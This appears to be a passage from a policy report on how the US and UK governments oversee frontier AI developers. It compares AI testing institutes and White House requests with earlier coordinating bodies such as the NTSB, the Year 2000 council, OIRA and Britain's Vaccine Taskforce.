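The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways the arrangement could miss a dangerous model. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risk. It also warns that a government collection of sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for attackers, which gives a careful developer a legitimate reason to withhold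 some information.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework on time, but the official who announced it did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 3 August 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported.

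Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test would help developers prepare for it and might help attackers. Keeping the procedure for handling findings secret is harder to justify. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer must answer a finding, whether officials test the repaired model, or who settles a disagreement, so they can't tell what counts as compliance or how often developers comply.

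The September accord doesn't fill this gap, because the audit reports go to a committee of each company's own board. The advantage over a government recommendation is that a board can order its managers to delay a release. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay, so they have more reason to excuse the managers than a government unit reading the same report would.

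On the day of the signing, according to Rugaber and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Trump said he would name someone within days to oversee the accord. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. It is too soon to call the accord a failure or to cite it as evidence that developers keep promises of this kind.

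### Who decides which customers get a new model

In July the White House's influence over developers seemed to go well beyond testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had each given selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities, to use for defence. Two people told CNBC that the companies had chosen these organisations until the government took over the selection (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

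A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But the government had lifted its June block on the two Anthropic models only after weeks of intense negotiation.

The two accounts may be closer than they appear. Officials can truthfully say they do not approve a model's public release while approving every organisation that gets it earlier. But if a developer offers a model only to selected organisations, there may be no other release, so officials who approve those organisations in effect control the launch.

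The reported arrangement also went further than the executive order. CNBC's source said a new clearinghouse, which the administration calls Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of approving access. The order describes the clearinghouse as a voluntary body for finding software flaws and distributing repairs. Under a separate clause, developers "collaborate" with the government in choosing partners. If officials treated collaboration as a right to reject partners, they gained a limited power to approve access without a statute.

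### A small office or the president's wider power

In June, OpenAI decided to limit GPT-5.6 at the request of the National Cyber Director's office and another White House office. This is the best American example in favor of a small coordinating office. It can be read as showing that officials who understand the danger and speak for the White House can hold back a release just by asking.

The other reading is that OpenAI cooperated because of the president's wider power. The export controls on Anthropic had just shown OpenAI's managers what might follow a refusal. In the inequality for voluntary cooperation, the controls raised both the probability of an unwelcome measure and OpenAI's estimate of how much it would harm the company.

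OpenAI may also have complied partly because the request fit what it was already doing. It already ran a restricted programme for its cybersecurity model and had its own reasons to be careful with a strong hacking tool. The request may have lengthened a limited launch that the company would have considered anyway, in which case accepting it was a smaller concession than it looks.

The second reading fits the evidence better. If expertise and a polite request were enough, the testing institutes should have obtained delays as well as repairs, but their published successes are nearly all repairs. The offices that obtained restrictions belonged to a White House that had just shown it could impose them. Further evidence may be secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's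 role to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or describe how officials stopped them, so we cannot tell how many developers yielded to a request and how many to a threat.

The small office still had to know that GPT-5.6 was coming, judge that it needed a limited launch, and reach OpenAI in time, which the export controls could not do by themselves. This is staff authority as Ries described it, in which advisers get results because a person with power adopts their judgment. A government that copied the office without something like the export controls behind it should expect weaker results.

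Informal pressure has drawbacks that a law could reduce. A company that receives a White House request has no written reasons to challenge and no obvious court to challenge them in. Officials can also favour one developer over another without anyone noticing. And the pressure only works on companies the US government can influence. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with the American models whose launches the government had held back. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, complained that other countries "won't play by our rules".

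### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the NSA made a more demanding request. The leading American developers had found that their unreleased models were unexpectedly good at looking for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments, messages and passwords secret. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and the American testing centre about their progress. The NSA was alarmed, partly because China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

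Accounts differ slightly on what the companies did. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all of them had paused, but a Reuters report the same day cited two people who said that all three had. In Geo News' copy of the report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the sources say that Google's research nearly stopped in November, and one says that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

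On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement that did not announce a pause. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Citing her sounds like a polite objection to a pause, although it doesn't contradict the reports that one was under way.

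If Reuters' sources are right, this is the strongest case so far of developers accepting a burdensome request that no published order required them to accept. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The developers also volunteered the information that led to the request. Few other cases seem to give as much support to Narayan's argument that companies confide in a government they regard as a partner.

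But the NSA is much larger than a small coordinating unit, with tens of thousands of people working at its headquarters site, and it has far more expertise in codebreaking than any AI institute. The companies may also have agreed with much of its reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said encryption was a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, and that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed. A testing institute that asked for a two-month pause because a model might be deceptive would have less standing and would probably meet more resistance.

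The NSA may not think requests are enough. It was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial customers could do with models, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would continue the research. His objection applies to laws as well as requests, since neither would bind a developer in another country.

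### Two American boards that can only recommend

Two older American bodies show what recommendations can achieve over a longer period. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft, train, ship and other transport accidents. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates explosions and leaks at refineries and chemical plants. Neither can write a safety rule or fine a company for ignoring its advice. They send recommendations to regulators, companies and trade associations, and track what the recipients do.

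The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and has long reported an acceptance rate of a little over 80%. The CSB, which began work in 1998, has issued roughly 1,000 and closed more than 80% of them. Both rates are impressive for bodies that cannot give orders, but they are not quite comparable, because one counts accepted recommendations and the other counts closed ones.

The NTSB's members and staff judge each reply and eventually close the recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable. They also accept a different measure if it achieves the same purpose. The acceptance rate is normally the number of acceptable closures divided by all closures, so open recommendations do not count against it. If a board made 100 recommendations and closed 70 of them, including 56 as acceptable, its acceptance rate would be 80%, even though recipients had carried out only 56% of its recommendations.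 The CSB's figure covers all closures, including a minority in which the recipient refused or did too little.

Both methods also leave out how long a recommendation takes to be adopted. After a fatal train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB called for automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Railways mostly resisted because of the cost. Congress required the systems on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. A recommendation that takes half a century and an act of Congress can still count as an acceptable closure. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so acceptance after decades would be worthless for AI.

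Three features probably help the boards:

- **Public reports.** A company that rejects a recommendation knows that journalists, customers and the families of victims can read it, and that the next accident will send them back to it.
- **Legal powers to investigate.** Both boards can enter accident sites and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. Their recommendations therefore rest on evidence that the company could not simply withhold.
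- **A regulator that must reply.** The transport secretary has 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing, and must give reasons for refusing. The Environmental Protection Agency and the labour secretary have 180 days to answer the CSB.

It is hard to say how much each feature contributes, because both boards have all three. Many of the NTSB's recommendations go to companies and associations that have no legal duty to reply but also often comply, which suggests that public reports and good evidence account for much of the boards' influence. The duty to reply does not guarantee action. In 2006 the CSB recommended that the federal workplace safety regulator write a general standard on combustible dust, which can explode in factories. Two years later a dust explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 people. The regulator began work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

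The boards also usually arrive after a disaster, when the danger is obvious and the public wants something done. No legislature can give an AI tester that advantage. An institute that tests a model before release asks a company to spend money preventing harm that has not happened, and if the effort succeeds, nobody sees the harm it prevented.

The AI bodies have few of the features that Congress gave the boards:

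| Feature | NTSB and CSB | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Yes | Some | Stopped in 2026 |
| Legal powers to investigate | Yes | No | No |
| A regulator that must reply | Yes | No | No |
| Public record of how recipients responded | Yes | Selected cases | Selected cases, up to 2025 |

The NSA has access to unreleased models and works alongside departments with real power over developers, so developers may comply with it more than with either institute. But it publishes little about what it finds in those models, so there may be less evidence of that compliance.

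The boards are also partial evidence against the worry that powers would destroy trust. Manufacturers routinely lend engineers to NTSB investigations, even though the board can subpoena the companies and publish criticism of them. Their motives are mixed, since an engineer on the inquiry can also present the company's side. Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over transport accidents. This protection is narrower than the one in H.R. 9363, because it limits lawsuits but leaves regulators free to act on what the board learns. That makes it the better model for a developer that reports a danger in its own system.

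Without waiting for Parliament, UK AISI could number every serious finding and publish, after a safe delay, whether the developer fixed it, how long that took, and whether the institute checked the repair. Developers might object, and under a voluntary system the institute would have to take their objections seriously. But even a list without company names would show how often a request from government testers leads to a change, and how often the developer releases the model before making one.

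## What coordinators in other fields achieved

The American accident boards mostly make recommendations after a disaster. Governments also appoint coordinators to get departments working together before one happens, and auditors and researchers have studied some of them closely. Six are worth comparing with AI units: a council on computer failures, a White House security office, a drug policy office, a reviewer of regulations, a British unit that pressed departments to meet public service targets, and a British taskforce that bought vaccines. Most of them worked mainly by influencing other departments, so they are most relevant to the fifth function of oversight, getting other departments to act.

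### The Year 2000 council

Many computers in the 1990s stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. In February 1998 President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen. Koskinen had been a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget.

*Executive Order 13073* (Clinton, 1998) required agency heads to give the Year 2000 computer problem their highest priority, to lend staff and provide information when council chair John Koskinen asked, and to send the council a representative who could commit the agency's resources. The order did not let Koskinen overrule agency heads. He had a staff of four, including himself, and expected to spend less than $2 million over two years (Washington Technology, 1998). He described his job as "coordinator, facilitator and catalyst" (*Council chair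 to be 'facilitator'*, Nextgov, 1998).

Much of the pressure on agencies came from OMB and Congress rather than the coordinator. OMB told agencies to finish repairs by March 1999, eight months earlier than planned, and ordered seven slow agencies to shift money from new projects to repairs. It also allocated the government's $3.35 billion emergency fund (*Koskinen*, Route Fifty, 1999). Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings, and one House subcommittee graded agencies on report cards.

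Koskinen was good at making leaders embarrassed to neglect the Y2K problem. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), he recalls inviting every state's Y2K coordinator to a meeting with the National Governors Association. He expected any state without a coordinator to appoint one quickly, since nobody wanted to be seen without a plan. He also told governors and company presidents that they didn't need to understand the problem, only to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior meeting.

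The share of major agencies' critical systems that were ready for the year 2000 rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% by December 1999. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, attributes the increase to a combination of central leadership, regular progress reports, pressure from Congress, extra money and partnerships with industry.

It is hard to say how much of this the council achieved. Agencies had started repairs before it existed, and GAO had an interest in how the effort was judged, because it had published more than 160 reports and testimonies on the problem. But the work clearly sped up after Koskinen arrived. In March 1998 the chairman of the House subcommittee had calculated that, at the current pace, agencies would fix only 63% of nearly 8,000 critical systems in time.

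The council also worked with private companies through more than 25 groups covering sectors such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. Companies wanted to fix their computers, but their lawyers warned that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law, or lead to lawsuits if the information was wrong. Koskinen persuaded Congress to pass a law in 1998 that limited these risks, and companies then shared much more. This is an encouraging precedent for getting AI developers to exchange safety findings. But a bank that ignored the date problem would have harmed itself first, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model may profit while other people are harmed.

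The country may not have needed all those repairs. Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem, but countries that had prepared much less also had few failures. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defended the spending but conceded that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". The committee suggested that other countries had made more late repairs than anyone realised. Testing had also shown that embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment, would fail far less often than experts had predicted. So there is good evidence that the coordinated effort got systems repaired, but weaker evidence that it averted a disaster.

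### The Office of Homeland Security

President George W. Bush created the Office of Homeland Security on 8 October 2001, less than a month after the September 11 attacks. Its director, Tom Ridge, was about as close to a head of government as a coordinator can be. He was a personal friend of the president and had Cabinet rank (Davis, 2002, *Organizing for Homeland Security*). He had an office in the West Wing and said he spoke to Bush at least once a day.

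Ridge had little formal power. *Executive Order 13228* (Bush, 2001) made him responsible for coordinating the government's work against terrorism and told departments to assist him, but left their existing authority unchanged. He could advise departments on their budgets and certify to OMB how much money he thought homeland security needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2004) found no sign that he tried to change a department's budget. His office received $25.5 million to start work and planned for 186 staff, 170 of them on loan from other agencies.

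Ridge did well with small, specific problems. He kept a Coast Guard cutter in New York harbour when the state's governor asked, and found money for the Postal Service to buy equipment to kill anthrax spores in the mail. But he did badly when a department stood to lose something. His aides proposed merging the agencies that guarded the border, and five Cabinet departments opposed this. The Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York City without consulting him, and an aide to the defence secretary explained, "We don't tell the Office of Homeland Security about recommendations, only about decisions."

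The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished negative from positive coordination. In negative coordination, each department checks a proposal only for harm to its own interests. In positive coordination, departments look together for the best overall plan, even if one of them loses out. A coordinator without authority can usually arrange negative coordination, but positive coordination tends to need someone who can overrule the department that loses out.

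In June 2002, eight months after creating the office, Bush proposed a full Department of Homeland Security, which Ridge went on to lead. The Congressional Research Service thinks the office's lack of success may have prompted the proposal. *The Creation of the Department of Homeland Security*, a conference paper, lists a vast but vague mandate, too few staff and no leverage over budgets among the office's weaknesses. Ridge also lost allies in Congress by refusing, on the president's instructions, to testify there.

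Destler and Daalder (2002), in *Advisors, Czars and Councils*, put more weight on the president, writing that Ridge needed stronger personal support from Bush than he had visibly received in his first seven months. They favoured giving Ridge more say over budgets, but warned that a new department could not include everyone who mattered, because the work also involved states, cities and private companies. They were right about the department's limits. It absorbed all or part of 22 agencies, but the FBI and CIA stayed outside it, so somebody still had to coordinate their work with the department's.

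An older coordinator suggests what Ridge was missing. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt put James Byrnes in charge of the Office of War Mobilization, which settled disputes between departments over industry and supplies. Byrnes could issue directives that agencies had a duty to carry out. Herman Somers, who had worked on the office's staff, drew seven principles from its success, which the Congressional Research Service sets out. Among other things, a coordinator should:

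- have the president's full confidence, and be known to have it;
- cover every agency involved, including the military;
- take up only disputes that departments cannot settle themselves;
- run no programmes, because an office that does becomes one more agency defending its own interests;
- keep a senior staff of no more than about 25.

Somers was judging an office he had served in, during a war, so loyalty and circumstance may have influenced his principles. But they fit Ridge's difficulties fairly well. They also suggest that a government should not ask its AI testing institute to settle disputes between departments, since an institute that runs large programmes has its own interests.

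### How the drug office certifies budgets

Congress created the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in 1988 to coordinate police, border, military and health agencies. Like Ridge, its director certifies budgets, but the director's power to do so comes from a statute and binds agencies at one important point. For fiscal year 2011, the office requested 99 full-time staff and about $401 million, according to ONDCP's *Fiscal Year 2011 Congressional Budget Submission* (2010). Most of that money was for grants and campaigns.

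The current procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, works like this:

1. By 1 July the director sends departments funding recommendations for the next budget year and the four after it.
2. Each agency sends the director its draft drug budget at the same time as it sends the draft to its own superiors, before OMB sees it.
3. The director decides whether the request is large enough to carry out the national drug strategy. If it isn't, the director tells the agency in writing what funding and projects would make it adequate.
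4. The agency must put that funding and those projects into its submission to OMB. If it changes its submission to do so, it must attach a statement of how the changes would affect its other work.
5. The director checks the submission and tells Congress whether it includes enough money. A negative answer is called decertification.

The director also has a small clearance power. An agency that wants to ask Congress to move more than $5 million of drug-control money, or more than 10% of a programme, needs the director's approval first. The agency can appeal to the president, and if the director does not answer within 30 days, the request counts as approved.

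The director does not decide how much an agency receives. OMB can cut the request, the president can settle a dispute either way, and Congress can pass a different budget. The office has leverage because it sees budgets while officials can still change them, and because a department that ignores it has to explain itself to the president's staff and to Congress.

GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) describes how this worked in the 1999 budget, under an earlier version of the law. The office reviewed 14 departments and agencies, which accounted for 93% of proposed drug spending, and decertified only the Defense Department. The Pentagon planned to spend $809 million on fighting drugs, and the drug office wanted another $141 million, partly for work in Mexico and the Andes. The defence secretary called this excessive and noted that he couldn't increase spending in the Andes until Congress gave him the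 authority. The drug office's director decertified the budget, wrote to senior officials and members of Congress, and appealed to OMB. The Pentagon ended up with $883 million, about half the increase the office had asked for.

The threat of decertification could also work. The health department's proposed budget left out drug treatment money that the office wanted, so the office drafted a decertification letter asking for at least $400 million more. After two meetings, the department added about $192 million for drug programmes, which its officials called an unusual concession. OMB then kept the new treatment money but cut other drug prevention and treatment funding by $75.6 million.

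GAO concluded that for three of the four agencies it studied in detail, certification had not increased the budget the president proposed. Two of them, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Customs Service, lowered their requests between summer and autumn and still received certificates. The office's analysts judged what was adequate and could accept less. Agencies seemed fairly content with the process. NCJRS, a US Justice Department reference service, summarises a 2011 audit in which officials at a majority of six agencies called the process somewhat or very effective at identifying priorities.

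Certification is even further removed from the results that matter. Deaths from drug overdoses in the United States rose from about 17,000 in 1999 to about 108,000 in 2022. A small White House office can't fairly be blamed for that rise, since doctors' prescribing and the spread of fentanyl contributed much more. But the case shows why a coordinator should not be judged by its influence on budgets. An AI unit with this power could make the health ministry ask for enough money to repair hospital computers. It would still need to find out whether hospitals made the repairs, and this power would not extend to the developer.

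### How OIRA clears regulations

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has stronger powers and a smaller staff. Its few dozen employees work inside the Office of Management and Budget, without a budget line of their own, and can hold up most of the important rules federal agencies want to issue. Congress created the office in 1980, but its clearance power comes from presidents, mainly through Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993.

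1. An agency tells OIRA which rules it is planning, and OIRA decides which are "significant". A rule counts if, for example, it would have an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, or would interfere with another agency's work.
2. The agency sends OIRA the draft of each significant rule, with an explanation of why the country needs it and an assessment of costs and benefits. For the most expensive rules, it must also analyse the alternatives.
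3. OIRA's staff examine the analysis and circulate the draft to other departments and White House offices. They also meet companies and campaigners who ask to be heard.
4. OIRA normally has 90 days. The head of OMB can add up to 30, and the agency's own head can ask for a longer extension.
5. OIRA clears the rule, usually after negotiating changes, or returns it with a letter explaining what is wrong. The agency can also withdraw it.
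6. If OIRA and the agency cannot agree, the president decides, or the vice president on the president's behalf.

While OIRA reviews a rule, the agency generally may not publish it. An agency that wants to act must therefore satisfy OIRA or persuade the president to overrule it, and few agency heads want to raise a minor question about costs with the president. Ridge, by contrast, had to go to the president himself, and the Pentagon could go ahead while he complained.

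In 2003 Congress's auditors examined 85 draft rules from health, safety and environmental agencies. Each rule had changed, been withdrawn by its agency or been returned by OIRA around the time of OIRA's review. The auditors found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. That is a lot of influence for such a small office, though the auditors had left out rules that passed through unchanged. OIRA's influence before review is harder to count, because agencies learn what it will object to and leave those provisions out of the first draft.

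Clearance may also create backlogs. A 2013 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how government works, found that OIRA reviews took about 50 days on average from 1994 to 2011, but 140 days in the first half of 2013. Some agency officials blamed White House reluctance to issue controversial rules before the 2012 election. A draft rule to protect workers from silica dust, which scars the lungs, stayed at OIRA for two and a half years.

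The 90-day limit did little to help, although the order in principle lets an agency publish once time runs out. Agency heads serve the same president as OIRA and can be pressed to request an extension. The drug office's 30-day rule on moving money is better designed, because approval is automatic unless the director objects. A legislature that gave an AI unit clearance power would have to choose between these defaults. Automatic approval protects developers from a slow or understaffed unit, but it would also let an overwhelmed unit accidentally approve the release of a model that might attack hospitals.

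OIRA's power depends on the president's authority over executive agencies, which he can order to submit their rules to it. In February 2025 President Trump extended the requirement to independent regulators, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. A president could use a similar order to make departments clear their purchases of frontier AI with a small office, but making developers clear their releases would take a statute.

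### Two British units

Tony Blair set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit in 2001, after winning re-election on promises to improve public services. Michael Barber ran it until 2005 with about 40 staff. The unit could not give orders to departments and had no money to offer them.

Barber concentrated on about 20 targets in health, education, crime and transport. Departments had to project, step by step, how performance would move from its current level to the target. The unit compared actual results with the projection, sent small teams to hospitals and schools to find out what was going wrong, and briefed Blair. Blair then questioned the responsible minister at regular meetings called stocktakes, so ministers could not ignore missed targets as they could an adviser's letter.

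Some results improved sharply. Official figures show that hospitals met the four-hour target for dealing with emergency patients in fewer than 80% of cases in 2002 and nearly 98% in 2005. In a 2006 study of targets in English health care, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how some hospitals cheated, for instance by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours. But Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which did not use the same tough targets, and found in 2008 that long waits for planned treatment had fallen more in England. Their study tested the whole English system, in which hospital managers could lose their jobs over missed targets, so it can't show how much the Delivery Unit added.

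In a 2014 study of the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, the Institute for Government, a British research organisation, emphasised Tony Blair's sustained personal attention and the unit's short list of priorities. Under Gordon Brown, the unit's work spread across 30 broad agreements, and its influence weakened. The coalition government closed it in 2010.

The government created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. Its chair, the investor Kate Bingham, reported directly to the prime minister and led a team of civil servants, military planners and people from the drug industry. A panel of ministers approved the taskforce's deals quickly, without the usual series of separate approvals.

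The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reviewed the Vaccine Taskforce's work in December 2020. By then ministers had signed contracts for up to 267 million doses of five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion on buying, making and delivering vaccines. On 8 December Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial. The auditors thought the government had been right to move fast when nobody knew which vaccines would work and many countries wanted them.

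### The six cases compared

| Unit | Deadline | Measurable goal | Hard power | Visible backing from the leader | Whom it had to move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 council | Fixed | Yes, systems repaired | No, but OMB had one | Yes | Departments and firms | Nearly all federal systems ready |
| Office of Homeland Security | No | No | No | Strong at first, weaker in disputes | Mainly departments | Lost major disputes |
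| Drug policy office | Yearly budget dates | Partly | Budget certification | Varied | Departments | Some larger budget requests |
| OIRA | Review period, often extended | No | Clearance | Usually, in private | Departments | Many rules changed |
| Delivery Unit | Target dates | Yes, service targets | No | Yes, regular meetings | Departments | Shorter waits, some cheating |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Urgent, no fixed date | Yes, doses secured | Money | Yes | Firms | Early supply of vaccines |

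The Year 2000 council and the Delivery Unit did well without binding powers of their own. Both had deadlines, numbers that anyone could check, and a leader who kept asking about progress. OIRA managed without a single measurable goal because agencies could not bypass it. Ridge had an excellent position in the White House, but agencies could bypass him, and nobody could say when the country would be secure enough or which department was behind.

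This suggests that a hard power and a measurable goal can partly substitute for each other in work with departments, but six cases are too few to separate the effects of five features. The Delivery Unit, for example, had both clear targets and Blair's attention, and its record alone doesn't show whether it would have done as well with only one of them.

Visible signs of backing can also mislead. Ridge had Cabinet rank and frequent access to the president, but lost when powerful colleagues objected. Blair's stocktakes were a better form of backing because he used his authority in them to press a particular minister on a particular target. Whether the head of government has sided with an AI unit against another department is better evidence of backing than the unit's rank or access.

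A measurable goal would be harder to find for AI than for hospital waits. Counting the models tested would reward quick, easy tests, and counting the serious findings that developers fixed before release would reward testers for labelling minor flaws as serious. The best goals would probably measure government's own work. For example, if testers discover that a new model can exploit a particular flaw, a prime minister could ask every week what share of hospitals had repaired it within 30 days.

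Selection bias is a bigger problem than the small number of cases. People write more about famous successes than about coordinators who achieved little, and those who ran the successes often write the history. Koskinen, Barber and Bingham all published accounts of their own work. Destler and Daalder (2001) noted in *How NOT to Reorganize for Homeland Security* that members of Congress already knew how weak drug and energy "czars" had been. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Coordinative Mechanisms* describes many varied coordinating arrangements in the US government alone, and few of them have been carefully evaluated.

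Suppose a country has had 60 coordinators, 40 of them with strong backing from the leader. Eight of those 40 succeeded, as did two of the other 20. Strong backing doubled the chance of success in this example, from 10% to 20%, but 32 of the coordinators who had it still failed. A researcher who studied only the ten successes would find that eight had strong backing, and might wrongly conclude that backing usually leads to success. Nobody has the real numbers, so the six cases can show how coordinators succeed but not how often.

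### Whether the Vaccine Taskforce is a good model for AI

British ministers have twice used the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for AI units. In April 2023 they announced £100 million for the team that later became UK AISI, and said they had modelled it on the vaccine effort. The UK AI Taskforce of 2026, chaired by Lord Vallance, also borrows from the Vaccine Taskforce. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser in 2020 and had pressed for a vaccine taskforce.

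The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce is partly sound. Both problems urgently required people the civil service did not have. UK AISI, like the Vaccine Taskforce, brought in outside specialists and earned the respect of the companies it dealt with. The Vaccine Taskforce is a good model for assembling experts, buying computing power, or funding research into safeguards.

The Vaccine Taskforce is a much weaker guide to oversight. It had billions of pounds to spend, and drug companies wanted to sell to it. Bingham's team had to choose well and negotiate hard, but both sides wanted a deal. A frontier developer doesn't need the British government's money in the same way, because it sells to businesses and consumers all over the world. In the hospital example, an overseer would be asking the developer to delay a sale.

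Refusing to buy a product does not stop its maker from selling it to others. In September 2021 the government cancelled its contract with Valneva, a French company that was to supply about 100 million vaccine doses. Valneva could still sell the vaccine elsewhere, and European regulators approved it the following year. A government that declined to buy a dangerous AI model would likewise protect only its own departments, and others could still use the model to attack hospitals.

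The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, not the taskforce, decided whether a vaccine was safe. It had legal power to keep a vaccine off the market, and it authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020. Bingham could therefore push for speed without having to judge whether the vaccine she had bought was safe enough to use. A minister who copied the whole vaccine effort for frontier AI would need a body with a similar power to refuse, separate from the taskforce that works with developers.

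## What AI ministers, councils and task forces can direct

The Vaccine Taskforce had one product to buy, plenty of money, and a chair who answered to the prime minister. Britain's AI Taskforce also has a chair who answers to the prime minister, but its job is far broader and the chair shares the lead with several other people.

Andy Burnham created it in July 2026, when he became prime minister and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* sets out how he divided that department's work:

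- The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates government, took AI strategy, the public sector's use of AI, and UK AISI.
- The renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took science and innovation.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which leads the modernisation of public services.

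Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the old department, became minister of state for AI, with posts in the Cabinet Office and the business department. He is the first AI minister to attend Cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026).

### Who answers to whom

The Cabinet Office announced most of the taskforce's reporting lines in July. Ollie Ilott is the taskforce's senior official, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

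| Person or body | Role | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister, leads the taskforce | The prime minister, but ranks below the heads of his two departments |
| Lord Vallance | Chairs the taskforce | The prime minister directly |
| Taskforce officials, under Ollie Ilott | Carry out AI strategy and spread AI through the public sector | Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who is Britain's most senior civil servant |
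| UK AISI, under Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Tests frontier models | The Cabinet Office, as part of Narayan's portfolio |

The heads of Narayan's two departments are the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, and Louise Haigh, who runs the Cabinet Office. Haigh is also First Secretary of State, a title that marks her as one of the prime minister's closest deputies, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*.

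Suppose UK AISI finds that a model three weeks from release can attack hospital software, just after the health service has agreed to buy the same developer's products. Narayan wants to ask the developer to delay the release. Vallance can advise the prime minister against this without going through Narayan, and the officials who would draft the request also answer to Romeo. *Kanishka Narayan*, an analysis by the consultancy Dods Political Intelligence, warns of "overlapping centres of influence" unless the government makes clear who controls the taskforce's budget, officials and final decisions. But if one person ignores a warning, having several routes to the prime minister means that it can still reach him through someone else.

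The taskforce has personal ties to the testers. Ilott was a founding director of UK AISI and had earlier been deputy head of the prime minister's private office, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Jade Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer at the same time. Someone with both jobs can explain a test result to the prime minister without a chain of officials simplifying it first.

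Such ties depend on the people, though. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, and the government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course" (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). It announced the change on 23 September, a day before Politico reported the White House's request to keep new models from British testers, so Burnham was losing his full-time AI adviser just as the dispute became public. Leung stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser.

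### What the minister controls

The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham's First Cabinet* explains that prime ministers invite ministers who don't head a department to attend Cabinet as a sign of their priorities. Rishi Sunak invited his immigration and security ministers. Keir Starmer invited his development minister, partly to make up for not bringing back a separate development department. An invitation can therefore substitute for a department, and Narayan was invited to attend Cabinet on the same day that AI lost its department.

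The invitation lets the AI minister argue with any minister about any policy. Dods Political Intelligence points out that it doesn't give him a secretary of state's authority over a department or its spending. Reynolds and Haigh keep that authority. Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, thought the AI minister might end up as a "first mate" instead of a captain.

Narayan can probably direct the taskforce's officials, whom he shares with Romeo, and, more loosely, UK AISI. The government's announcements gave the taskforce no separate budget or headcount. His official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists 14 areas of responsibility, from semiconductors to AI for science, but no legal powers. That is normal for a minister of state, because British statutes usually give powers to a secretary of state, and junior ministers use them in that person's name.

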